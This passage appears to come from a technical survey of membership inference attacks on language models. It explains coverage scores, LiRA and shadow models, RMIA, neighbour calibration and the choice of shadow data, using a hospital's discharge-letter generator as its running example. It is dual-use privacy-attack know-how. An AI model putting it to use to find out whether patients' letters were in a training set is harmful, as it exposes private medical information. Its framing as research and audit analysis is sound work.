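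Suppose a letter ends "discharged home on a reducing course of prednisolone with clinic review", and the generator writes "discharged home on a course of antibiotics with clinic review". If only matching runs of at least three words count, "discharged home on a" and "with clinic review" count and "course of" does not. The matches cover 7 of the 11 words in the real ending, a score of 0.64. It makes sense to take the highest score across attempts, because a model that has memorised a text may reproduce it in only one attempt out of fifty. The AUC rose as the number of continuations increased.

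The table compares coverage with the ordinary loss, which requires the model's probabilities, for one open model on each test set.

| Members and non-members | Target model | AUC, coverage | AUC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia texts from before 2017 and from 2023 or later | LLaMA-65B | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles | LLaMA-65B | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Instruction data that the developers used and data they rejected | TÜLU-65B | 0.85 | 0.92 |
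| Random split of the Pile, a large public text collection | Pythia-12B | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Of these test sets, only the Pile draws members and non-members from the same source, as the membership inference game requires. On the Pile, coverage and loss were both barely better than guessing. In the other test sets, members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier on the words in the WikiMIA texts, without querying any language model. It found 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published attack that did query a model had found 43.2%.

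The same objection applies to the highest scores for coverage. On passages from books, coverage had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.91 against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The members came from well-known books and the non-members from books published in 2023 or later. The word classifier reached 0.914 on that test set, and still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test passages. On Wikipedia articles, coverage had an AUC of 0.84 against GPT-4 when the members and non-members were different articles from different years, but 0.57 when they were older and newer versions of the same articles. Part of that fall may be because two versions of an article share text, which makes them harder to tell apart. Even so, the AUC of 0.84 against GPT-4 is poor evidence of how well the attack could work on the hospital's letters.

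### One word at a time

In a long continuation, one early departure from the true text also affects everything after it. If a letter reads "admitted with breathlessness" and the generator completes "admitted with" as "chest pain", the rest of its text will be about chest pain, even if it trained on the letter. He and colleagues therefore argue that only the first word generated after each prompt is informative. Their method gives the model the true text up to each word in turn, takes one generated word, and measures how close it is in meaning to the true word. If the true word is "breathlessness", generating "dyspnoea" is evidence that the model gave the true word a high probability, but generating "banana" is not.

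They estimate probabilities from closeness using another language model, GPT-2 xl, whose probabilities are public. They fit a straight line relating closeness to log probability in that model, then apply the line to the target. On WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, the estimated probabilities gave an AUC of 0.64, as good as the real ones. They say that shadow models inspired this step, but GPT-2 xl is not a shadow model in the sense used here, because the attacker does not train it and learns nothing from it about members and non-members. The attacker uses it only to convert closeness to log probability. The slope of the line was similar in the four open models they checked (3.47 to 3.83).

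Yi and Li sample the next word repeatedly and average how close the samples are to the actual word. Sampling long continuations instead lowered the AUC against Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts from 0.701 to 0.558. They also put unrelated non-member texts in front of a text and measure how much its score changes, because such a prefix tends to disturb the model's predictions more on members. Without this step, the AUC fell to 0.574.

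Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, add a second prefix made of known members and compare the target's predictions after each prefix. They test three commercial models from 2025 on Wikipedia texts from 2015–2016 and from 2025, and report AUCs of 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.663 for Claude-4.5-Haiku. Here too, the members and non-members come from different periods.

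These attacks decide about one text at a time, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out. The paper proposes testing for an entity instead, much as Song and Shmatikov tested for a person.

### What replaces the shadow model

Hallinan and colleagues' coverage attack needs no shadow model or other language model, but it does need a threshold, because a coverage of 0.64 alone does not show whether a letter is a member. This need is not visible in the AUC, which summarises all thresholds. Hallinan and colleagues also set aside 5% of each test set, with known answers, to choose settings such as how to combine the scores. The hospital's investigator has no letters with known answers unless they train a shadow generator to produce them or find letters that the hospital cannot have used, such as ones written after it built the model. Those later letters would differ in date from the members,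 which is the flaw in the Wikipedia tests.

Coverage also does not account for how predictable a letter is. An attacker could measure how well a shadow generator completes the same letter and subtract that, but this requires training a shadow generator, which the method was meant to avoid.

Prefix attacks get their comparison from the target model itself, so their results depend on the texts in the prefix. Niu and colleagues used seven known members and seven known non-members. With correct labels, the AUC against Pythia-6.9B on 32-word texts was 0.848. Swapping three members with three non-members lowered it to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. Correctly labelled prefixes from GitHub, which are mostly code, gave 0.565. Synthetic prefixes gave 0.753 and would suit an attacker who knows no members.

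Sampling also takes many queries. Niu and colleagues sampled each word from the commercial models 10 times in each of three contexts, so a 32-word text takes 960 queries and a 400-word letter would take 12,000. Ten samples is still a small number. Results also vary a great deal between studies. Yi and Li report an AUC of 0.867 for their attack on Claude-4.5-Haiku, but Niu and colleagues got 0.605 when they ran the same attack on the same benchmark with its official settings.

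## Comparing a text's loss across shadow models trained with and without it

Loss, word ranks and coverage all depend on how predictable a text is, as well as on whether the model trained on it. To isolate the effect of training, an attacker has to estimate how well a similar model would do on the text without training on it, and adjust for that, a step called calibration. The most thorough method is to train some shadow models with the text and others without it, then see which group the target model resembles more closely on that text.

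### Why one cut-off fails

Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in models that had trained on it with its loss in models that had not. The images varied in how unusual they were, meaning how high their loss was in models that had not trained on them, and in how easy they were to fit. Training on an easy-to-fit image brought its loss almost to zero, while a hard-to-fit image kept a fairly high loss. Unusual images were not always the ones that were hard to fit.

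No single cut-off suits all of these records. A strict one misses members that are hard to fit, and a lenient one flags non-members that would have low loss under any model. A separate cut-off for each class doesn't solve this, because records of the same class also differ in difficulty.

The loss rule is much better at identifying non-members than members. When Carlini and colleagues tested it, it did no better than guessing on the 1% of images with the lowest losses, but every image in the 1% with the highest losses was a non-member. Training on a record would have lowered its loss, so a very high loss is strong evidence that the model never trained on it.

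### Deriving the likelihood-ratio attack

Suppose the investigator could train the hospital's generator repeatedly, each time on a fresh random set of letters plus the one in question. Each run would produce a slightly different model because the other letters and the random choices in training change. Let Q_in be the distribution of these models, and Q_out the distribution of models trained without the letter. The hospital's actual generator, f, came from one of the two, and the investigator has to decide which.

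The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical theorem from 1933, gives the best way to decide between two fully specified explanations. Among all tests with the same false-positive rate, the one with the highest true-positive rate flags the letter when this ratio is above a threshold:

Λ = p(f | Q_in) / p(f | Q_out)

Flagging an outcome raises the false-positive rate in proportion to how probable the outcome is when the model was trained without the letter. It also catches members in proportion to how probable the outcome is when the model was trained with the letter. For a fixed limit on the false-positive rate, an attack therefore catches the most members by flagging the outcomes with the highest ratio of the second probability to the first, and stopping when it reaches the limit.

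Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a model with millions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the whole model with a single number, its loss ℓ on the record:

Λ = p(ℓ | trained with the record) / p(ℓ | trained without it)

The lemma now guarantees only the best test that uses the loss, and only if both distributions are right. Estimating them is the job of the shadow models. Carlini and colleagues assume that each distribution is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, so they need only its mean μ and its spread σ (the standard deviation):

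p(ℓ) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, assumes that losses follow a Gaussian distribution. This lets the attacker estimate how rare a loss is even if it lies beyond anything the shadow models produced. An attacker who only counted losses from 256 shadow models could not aim for a false-positive rate below 1 in 256. But LiRA's estimates are wrong if the real distribution doesn't have Gaussian tails.

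A classifier's losses are not normally distributed, so for images Carlini and colleagues first convert the probability p of the correct class to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly normal. Language models seem not to need this conversion. On a 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of 0.678 with the ordinary loss and 0.576 with averaged logits. Averaging over hundreds of words probably makes the loss close to normal.

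In full, the attack has four steps:

1. Gather a pool of records that includes all the ones to be tested.
2. Train N shadow models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of the models have trained on any given record.
3. For each record, calculate the mean and spread of its loss in the models trained with it, and the same in the models trained without it.
4. Query the target for its loss on the record, calculate the ratio, and flag the record if the ratio is above a threshold.

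The same N models serve for every record in the pool, so testing 10,000 letters requires no more training than testing one.

### Two texts worked through

Suppose text A is a discharge letter about a rare disorder and text B is a routine letter made up mostly of stock phrases. The losses below are invented.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Shadow models trained with the text: mean loss (spread) | 2.0 (0.2) | 1.0 (0.2) |
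| Shadow models trained without it: mean loss (spread) | 2.6 (0.3) | 1.05 (0.2) |
| Height of the "with" curve at the target's loss | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Height of the "without" curve at the target's loss | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| Ratio | 5.3 | 1.03 |

For text A, the target model's loss is half a standard deviation above the mean for the shadow models trained with the text, so the height of their normal curve at that loss is 1/(0.2 × 2.507) × e^(−0.125) = 1.76. The same loss is 1.67 standard deviations below the mean for the models trained without the text, where the height is 1/(0.3 × 2.507) × e^(−1.389) = 0.33. The ratio of the two heights is 5.3.

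The loss rule would pick text B as the likelier member because its loss is less than half of text A's, but LiRA picks text A. The target's loss on text B equals the average for models trained on it, but the average for models that never saw it is almost as low. Even a loss of 0.6 on text B, which is 2 spreads below the average with the text and 2.25 spreads below the average without it, would have given a ratio of only 1.7. Training on text B changes its loss so little that no plausible loss could show whether the target was trained on it.

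A ratio of 5.3 is moderate evidence. If half of the letters under test are members, the probability that text A is a member is 84%. If 1 in 100 are, it is only 5%.

### The offline version

The attack described so far is the online version, which requires the attacker to have the record before training the shadow models. An investigator who receives another patient's letter next month would have to train a new batch of models.

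In the offline version, the attacker trains the shadow models in advance without the records under test and fits only the "without" curve. The score is one minus the probability that a model trained without the record would have a loss as low as the target's. That probability is 4.8% for text A and 40% for text B, so their scores are 0.95 and 0.60.

The offline version doesn't measure how training on a record would change its loss. Suppose a third letter has the same "without" curve as text A, but training on it lowers its average loss only from 2.6 to 2.5, with a spread of 0.3. If the target's loss is 2.1, the offline score is again 0.95. The online ratio is only about 1.6, because a loss of 2.1 would be unusually low whether or not the target had trained on the letter. The difference between the attacks was modest on images, where the offline attack found at most 20% fewer members than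 the online one with the same number of shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

An attacker with one shadow model cannot estimate a spread for each text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that if every text has the same spread, offline LiRA ranks texts by the shadow model's loss minus the target's. The difference is 0.5 for text A and 0.05 for text B.

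Calibration by subtraction is older than LiRA. In 2019 Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues compared the target's loss on a record with the midpoint between the two shadow averages, which is 2.3 for text A. Lauren Watson and colleagues later used only the average loss of the models trained without the record. Carlini and colleagues call the 2019 attack the most direct influence on LiRA. LiRA also uses the spread of the losses in each group of shadow models, because a drop of 0.5 is stronger evidence of membership when a text's loss varies little between models.

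### The GPT-2 result

Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on text, using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles that they split into a million sentences. They trained a small GPT-2 model on half of the sentences for 20 epochs, and trained 256 shadow models in the same way. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 1.4% of the members, or about 7,000 of the 500,000 training sentences, and wrongly flagged about 500 of the 500,000 other sentences. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it found 0.09% of the members, or about 450, and wrongly flagged about 5 sentences.

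The loss rule found 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no better than guessing. Subtracting the average loss of the shadow models trained without the sentence raised this to 1.1%. The full offline attack reached 1.2% and the online one 1.4%, so most of the improvement on text came from this calibration. The refinements mattered much more on CIFAR-10, where comparing with the midpoint found 1.7% of members and the full online attack found 8.4%.

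This result is now mainly of historical interest because developers of large language models usually make a single pass over most of their data, and because the test sentences were short.

### Four thousand models

Hayes and colleagues wanted to know whether membership inference fails on language models because the models leak little or because researchers had used weak attacks to save money. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web text. For each test they drew a pool twice the size of the training set and trained every model on a random half, so members and non-members came from the same source. They used the online version of LiRA as the attack.

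In the main test, each model made one pass over its data, which contained 20 tokens per parameter. This widely used ratio is meant to give the best model for a fixed computing budget. Each attack used 128 shadow models.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
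| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The AUC never reached 0.7, and it did not rise steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results, since the training data grew in proportion to the model, and they could not fully explain the pattern. In another experiment, a model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.573 after one pass over the training data. That is 0.11 below the table's figure for the same design, probably because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters, was different. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from training settings rather than size.

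With the training set held at about 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more at every false-positive rate examined. When the amount of training data varied for the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 with very small and very large training sets.

Adding shadow models helped less and less. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and doubling from 128 to 256 raised it by 0.2%. Training more than 256 would therefore not have made the attack effective.

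Repeated training raised the attack's AUC considerably. Over ten passes through 7 million texts, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797. With only about 524,000 texts, it was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after thirteen. In the ten-pass run, though, the attack found fewer members at some low false-positive rates after the later passes than after the earlier ones, so the rise in AUC overstates how many more members an attacker could identify with confidence.

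### Which texts the attack finds

Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training set of a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass. Of these, 713 were in the training set. The attack did better than guessing, which would have found about 500, but 287 of its most confident answers were wrong.

They then checked whether the model could reproduce these texts by giving it the first 50 tokens of each and calculating the probability that it would generate the next 50 exactly. Even for the member that was easiest to extract, the probability was only about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no link between a text's membership score and how easy it was to extract. Training can lower a text's loss enough for a shadow-model attack to detect even when the model can't recite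 the text, so an auditor can't treat a failed extraction as evidence that a text was not in the training data. They tested only one fairly small model after a single pass over its training data, so the result does not rule out a link in models that have memorised more.

The most vulnerable texts tended to be longer, contain more unusual words and appear later in training. Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. When they added 1,000 images with random wrong labels to a training set, the loss on those images differed much more between models trained with and without them than it did for ordinary images.

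Results for individual texts were also unstable. Hayes and colleagues used each of 128 models, trained on different random halves of about 16.8 million texts, as the target in turn. The attack's average probability of correctly identifying a member was 0.543. For a typical text, this probability varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.143, enough to change a result from "member" to "non-member" or the reverse. A patient's result could therefore depend on the order in which the hospital's software processed the letters.

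### What this implies for larger models

Because LiRA is one of the strongest attacks, Hayes and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks in the same setting. If the pattern holds, attackers should learn little about a typical text that a very large model saw once. But their largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, and the AUC did not follow a clear trend even within the range they tested. Extending the results to models hundreds of times larger is therefore a guess. They also gave the attacker the exact training recipe and a pool containing the target's own data.

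These experiments did not establish how well the attack works on heavily repeated texts. Removing duplicates from C4 barely changed the AUC (0.683 before, 0.680 after), but the method removed only about 14 million of 365 million texts. The experiments also did not include models that had gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Banaei and colleagues tested a model with about as many parameters as the largest one in that study but far more training text. OLMo 2 1B, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. The institute publishes the training data and their order. Banaei and colleagues reran mid-training after inserting one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The documents in each pair were matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one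 to insert. The institute's own run was identical except that it lacked the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect shadow model.

The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training on a document lowered its loss relative to its partner by an average of 0.022, and the loss was lower in 85% of pairs. The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.519. Subtracting the official run's loss raised the AUC to 0.767, but this attack found 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Dividing each difference by an estimate of its noise, which depends on the document's length, raised the share found to 8.8%.

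A real attacker would not have that official run. An official run trained on the same data in a different order, which is closer to what an attacker could train, gave an AUC of 0.745. The published model from just before mid-training gave only 0.603, so this public model was a poor substitute for retraining.

More shadow models would probably not have helped much, because the two official runs had almost identical losses on documents that neither had trained on, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 between them. The main difficulty was that inserting documents also changed the model's predictions for similar documents. The loss on scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out fell by 0.042, while training on a particular paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. If a hospital generator trained on cardiology letters were compared with a shadow model that had seen no cardiology,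 it could appear to have trained on any cardiology letter.

Repetition made detection much easier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. The figures for repeated papers are rough, since each rests on only about 100 pairs. The model also forgot documents as training continued. By the end of the stage, those inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect, compared with about 82% for those inserted late. All of the insertions came in roughly the last 1% of the model's training, so the results don't show how detectable a text would be if the model had trained on it once during the 4-trillion-token stage, though the forgetting suggests it would be harder to detect.

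### How many shadow models, and at what cost

Carlini and colleagues trained each CIFAR classifier in about six minutes, so 256 of them took about a day of computing. Language models take far more computation. Training 128 copies of the largest model in the Hayes study means processing about 2.6 trillion tokens, and training 128 copies of OLMo 2 1B from scratch would mean processing more than 500 trillion.

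LiRA needs many models mainly because it estimates a spread for every record, and a spread estimated from a few values is unreliable. In the original tests, the benefit of more models tapered off beyond 64. With fewer than 64, Carlini and colleagues got better results by using the same spread for all records while still estimating a separate average for each. With this change, 16 models did nearly as well as their best attack.

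Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, also identifies the spread as a main bottleneck and recommends a simpler attack when there are fewer shadow models. His attack starts from a prior assumption about the spread and adjusts it as data come in, so it doesn't need to switch between a shared spread and separate ones. In the offline setting it beat LiRA on 10 of 12 test beds. Evaluations on small classifiers still often use 256 shadow models, the original number, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) does.

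### RMIA: comparing with other records

LiRA compares a record with itself across models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that it should also compare the record with others. Their attack, RMIA, first divides the target's probability for a record x by the average probability across the shadow models. It does the same for many random records z from the same population, then counts how often x comes out ahead:

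score(x) = share of records z for which [p(x) / p̄(x)] ÷ [p(z) / p̄(z)] ≥ γ

Here p is the target's probability, p̄ is the shadow models' average, and γ is a setting of 1 or more. Suppose γ is 1 and the attacker compares text A with 1,000 letters that the hospital did not use. If the target's advantage over the shadow models is at least as large on text A as on 970 of those letters, the score is 0.97. Flagging letters that score 0.97 or more should produce about 3% false positives. Because the comparison letters show what is normal, the attacker needs less information from shadow models.

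The results below are for CIFAR-10, in the offline setting.

| Shadow models | AUC, RMIA | AUC, LiRA | Members found at 0.01% false positives, RMIA | Members found at 0.01% false positives, LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.532 | 1.19% | 0.48% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 1.71% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.546 | 2.91% | 0.97% |
| 127 | 0.717 | 0.552 | 4.18% | 1.37% |

With one shadow model, RMIA reaches most of the AUC it has with 127, but it makes less than a third as many confident identifications. Zarifzadeh and colleagues note that offline LiRA did much worse in their experiments than in the original paper, even though they used the original code, so the table may overstate RMIA's advantage. With 254 models in the online setting, the two attacks had almost the same AUC (0.723 for RMIA and 0.720 for LiRA).

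RMIA's advantage on images with one or two shadow models did not carry over to text. On a language model with 140 million parameters, Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA did better with 1 or 2 shadow models and RMIA with 4 to 16, after which LiRA moved ahead again. With 4 models, the AUC was 0.643 for RMIA and 0.594 for LiRA. With 64, it was 0.658 for RMIA and 0.678 for LiRA. They ran the online versions, so their test does not exactly repeat the one on images. In a separate offline test on a smaller language model, RMIA beat LiRA.

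RMIA also needs many comparison records. Its score can take only as many values as there are records to compare with, so an attacker aiming for a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 100,000 records and has to compare every tested text with each one. An investigator with a few hundred spare discharge letters could not achieve a rate close to that.

### Shadow models that share parts

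Training many shadow models at once can also reduce computation. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several interchangeable sub-networks called experts. Four such layers with four experts each give 256 possible routes through the network, each of which can act as a shadow model. Routes that use the same expert share the computation needed to train it.

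The routes must still behave like separate models. Bai and colleagues first tried making extra shadow models by randomly deleting some parameters from trained ones, but this failed, partly because the copies shared the originals' training data and produced similar outputs. In the shared design, they therefore assign training records to routes at random, keep the assignment fixed, and penalise routes for producing similar outputs. They then train selected routes a little further so that these fit their training data about as closely as an independent model would.

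For LiRA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this reduced shadow-model training time by 82% to 91%. In one offline test, training time fell from 15.4 hours to 1.6 hours, while the AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.84. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members found by the online attack fell from 55% to 53% in one test and from 36% to 31% in the worst case.

Models drawn as routes from the same network are not independent, and the benefit of drawing more routes faded beyond 32. The method also requires changing the shadow models' architecture, and it needs plenty of data because each route is trained on only part of it. Bai and colleagues tested it only on image classifiers.

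### Calibrating with neighbouring records

The method that needs the least compute trains no shadow models. Offline LiRA uses shadow models only to estimate how a model would score a record it had not trained on. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) instead estimates this from the target model's own scores on similar records outside its training set. The method fits a Gaussian to these scores and checks how far the score of the record in question lies above them.

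Rita and colleagues tried two sources of neighbours: the most similar images in a held-out test set, and variations of the image produced by an image generator. They found no reliable way to choose in advance how far a neighbour should be from the original, because the right distance varies from record to record. A neighbour that is too far away may be easier or harder than the original. If it is too close, it benefits from the target's memory of the original and scores like a member, which hides the difference the attack needs.

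The best version of the neighbour attack scores the neighbours on a copy of the target saved early in training, before it had memorised much. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 85.0% of members on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.0% for offline LiRA and 23.4% for an earlier method that also trains no extra models. These rates are so high because the test images were given wrong labels to encourage memorisation. Against a target trained with RelaxLoss, a defence meant to reduce such leaks, the gap was much wider, with 21.5% for the neighbour attack and 69.2% for LiRA.

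An auditor working for the hospital might have an early copy of the generator, but the outside investigator would not. Rita and colleagues left language models to future work. The attack on Pythia-6.9B that compared a text with altered versions of itself used a similar idea and performed only slightly better than the ordinary loss. A suitable distance may be especially hard to find for a discharge letter, because changing a few words leaves most of the memorised phrases in place, while a letter about another patient may be easier or harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

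## Choosing the shadow data

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers gave the attacker shadow data from the same pool as the target's training data. The hospital's investigator would have to find their own. The options, roughly from best to worst, are:

| Source | What the attacker must have | For the hospital's generator |
|---|---|---|
| The same population | Records from the source that supplied the training data | Letters that the hospital wrote in the same years but did not train on |
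| A noisy version of it | Similar records with errors or gaps | The same letters after poor scanning |
| A related public corpus | A public collection of similar, or at least comparable, records | Letters from other hospitals, or medical articles |
| General statistics | How often each feature occurs | Frequencies of diagnoses, ages and drugs |
| The target's own answers | Enough access to send a great many queries | Text that the generator writes |

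The order is only a rough guide, because some shadow data that work well for training an attack classifier are nearly useless for calibration.

### The same population, clean or noisy

An attacker with records from the right population still has to decide how many to collect and how much to worry about errors in them. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested how both factors affect the attack. They used logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, for the target, shadow and attack models. On CIFAR-10 and on the purchase data with 50 shopping styles, attack accuracy kept rising as they added shadow records. With 20 styles it levelled off at about 700 records. With 10 styles it rose, then fell, and was flat by 1,000 records.

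To test noise, they scaled every value in the shadow records to between 0 and 1 and added a random amount between 0 and σ, raising σ from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on the purchase data. Adding the same noise to the records under test reduced accuracy much more. They conclude that an attacker with limited resources should first get an accurate copy of the record to be tested, then collect more shadow data, and only then try to make the shadow data more exact.

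The type of noise may partly explain the purchase result. Each entry in a purchase record is 0 or 1, and adding noise of at most 1 never lifts a 0 above a 1, so the noisy records could still show which products a person had bought. Shokri and colleagues also tested location data, in which each record has 446 yes-or-no entries for the areas of Bangkok and the types of place that a person visited. There they used a harsher kind of noise, replacing a random 10% or 20% of the entries in the shadow data with random values. Precision fell from 0.678 with clean data to 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%, while recall rose from 0.98 to 0.99 and 1.00.

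Half of the tested records were members, so these figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 47% of non-members with clean shadow data, 50% with 10% noise and 63% with 20%. Adding 10% noise did little harm, as Shokri and colleagues point out, but the attack already produced many false alarms without noise.

### Unrelated data for attacks on classifiers

Salem and colleagues dropped the requirement that the shadow data resemble the training data. They trained the single shadow model of their simplified attack on one dataset and attacked targets trained on another. The table compares the results with those for shadow data from the target's own population. The last two rows are for models built with Google's service.

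| Target's training data | Unrelated shadow data | Precision / recall, unrelated data | Precision / recall, same population |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of faces | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Newsgroup posts | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Newsgroup posts | Purchases, 10 styles | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Purchases, 100 styles | Locations | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.89 |
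| Locations | Purchases, 100 styles | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.89 / 0.86 |

A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts can help attack a photograph classifier, even though it learns a different task, because overfitted models make more confident predictions on records they trained on, whatever the records are about. Salem and colleagues plotted the three highest probabilities for the photograph and newsgroup models and found that members of the two datasets clustered together, so a single line could separate members from non-members in both.

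For MNIST digits and purchases with 10 styles, the plot showed no clear clusters, and the transfer failed. But Shokri and colleagues had barely beaten guessing on those two datasets even with matching shadow data, so there was little to transfer. The successes come mostly from badly overfitted target models, and the averages don't show how many members the attack could find while raising very few false alarms.

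### Unrelated data for attacks on text generators

Song and Shmatikov tried the same thing with their audit of text generators. For the shadow data, they replaced Reddit comments with Wikipedia articles for the next-word predictor, TED talks with proceedings of the European Parliament for the translator, and film dialogue with technical-support chats for the dialogue model. The replacement corpora had no author labels, so the researchers cut them into random portions and treated each portion as one person's writing.

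With 500 ranked words visible, the change lowered accuracy only slightly in the translation audit (from 0.972 to 0.970) and the dialogue audit (from 0.935 to 0.925). Accuracy fell more in the Reddit audit.

| Words listed | Shadow data | AUC | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Reddit | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| 500 | Wikipedia | 0.992 | 0.905 | 0.988 | 0.820 |
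| 100 | Reddit | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.765 | 0.650 |
| 100 | Wikipedia | 0.714 | 0.585 | 0.549 | 0.950 |
| 50 | Reddit | 0.648 | 0.605 | 0.606 | 0.600 |
| 50 | Wikipedia | 0.659 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.980 |

With 500 words, the AUC hardly changed, so the audit still ranked members above non-members. But the cut-off that the attack classifier had learned from Wikipedia was too strict for Reddit, so the audit missed 18% of members, though it wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members. With 50 words, the cut-off was far too lenient. The audit flagged 98% of members and 97% of non-members, although its AUC was slightly higher than with Reddit shadow data. An auditor who looked only at AUC would have noticed neither error, and could not have told from the shadow data whether the cut-off was too strict or too lenient.

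The cut-off can also fail when the shadow data are right but the queries are not, as happened with the comments disguised by translation. Song and Shmatikov also tested people when only part of their writing was in the target's training data, without making the same change for the shadow models. When half of a person's text had not been used to train the translation model, the audit found almost no members, yet its AUC stayed high.

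### When calibration loses its power

*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) reports a much less encouraging result for attacks that calibrate. The targets were copies of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. Each attack divided the target's likelihood for a text by the likelihood from one shadow model of the same size. The researchers then varied the shadow model's training data.

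| Shadow model | AUC, news | AUC, tweets | AUC, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Public GPT-2 with no further training | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Trained on other news categories, or on tweets about mental health | 0.78 | 0.81 | – |
| Trained on news from another collection, or on tweets labelled for offensive language | 0.75 | 0.77 | – |
| Trained on a different part of the target's own dataset | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

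Related text was barely better than no further training. On news, summaries from the same collection about other topics gave an AUC of 0.78, and summaries from another collection about much the same topics gave 0.75. Only text that matched on both counts gave 0.94. The gap was wider when the threshold wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. The attack on the news model then found 18.9% of members with matching shadow data, and between 4.2% and 4.9% with any of the alternatives. At 0.01% false positives, all of them found about 0.16%, but these figures are rough because that threshold allows only six false alarms among 60,000 non-members.

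The amount of text may explain part of the result for tweets, since the related sets held 20,000 and 25,000 tweets and the target trained on 150,000, but it can't explain the result for news, where every shadow set had 60,000 summaries. Mattern and colleagues also kept whichever version of each shadow model gave the best attack, which a real attacker could not do without knowing some members.

An attack that used no shadow data did about as well as one that used related text as shadow data. It compared the target's loss on a text with its average loss on 100 altered versions, which were made by using BERT to swap single words. The AUC was 0.79 on news, 0.77 on tweets and 0.62 on Wikipedia.

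Mattern and colleagues trained shadow models on the matching data for different lengths of time and ran the attack at each stage. Even with the right data, the attack worked best when the shadow model's perplexity on unseen text was about the same as the target's, and most of the improvement came only when the two were very close. On news, the target's perplexity was 30.0 and the public GPT-2's was 56.8.

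### Do the two methods need different kinds of similarity?

One explanation for these results is that the attacks use shadow models differently. An attack classifier learns a general rule, for instance that rare words rank higher in text the model trained on. Its shadow models can be trained on a different subject from the target's, as long as they show a similar gap between members and non-members. Calibration uses a shadow model to estimate how hard one particular text is to predict, and a model that wasn't trained on the subject gives a bad estimate, even if it responds to its own training texts exactly as the target responds to its own.

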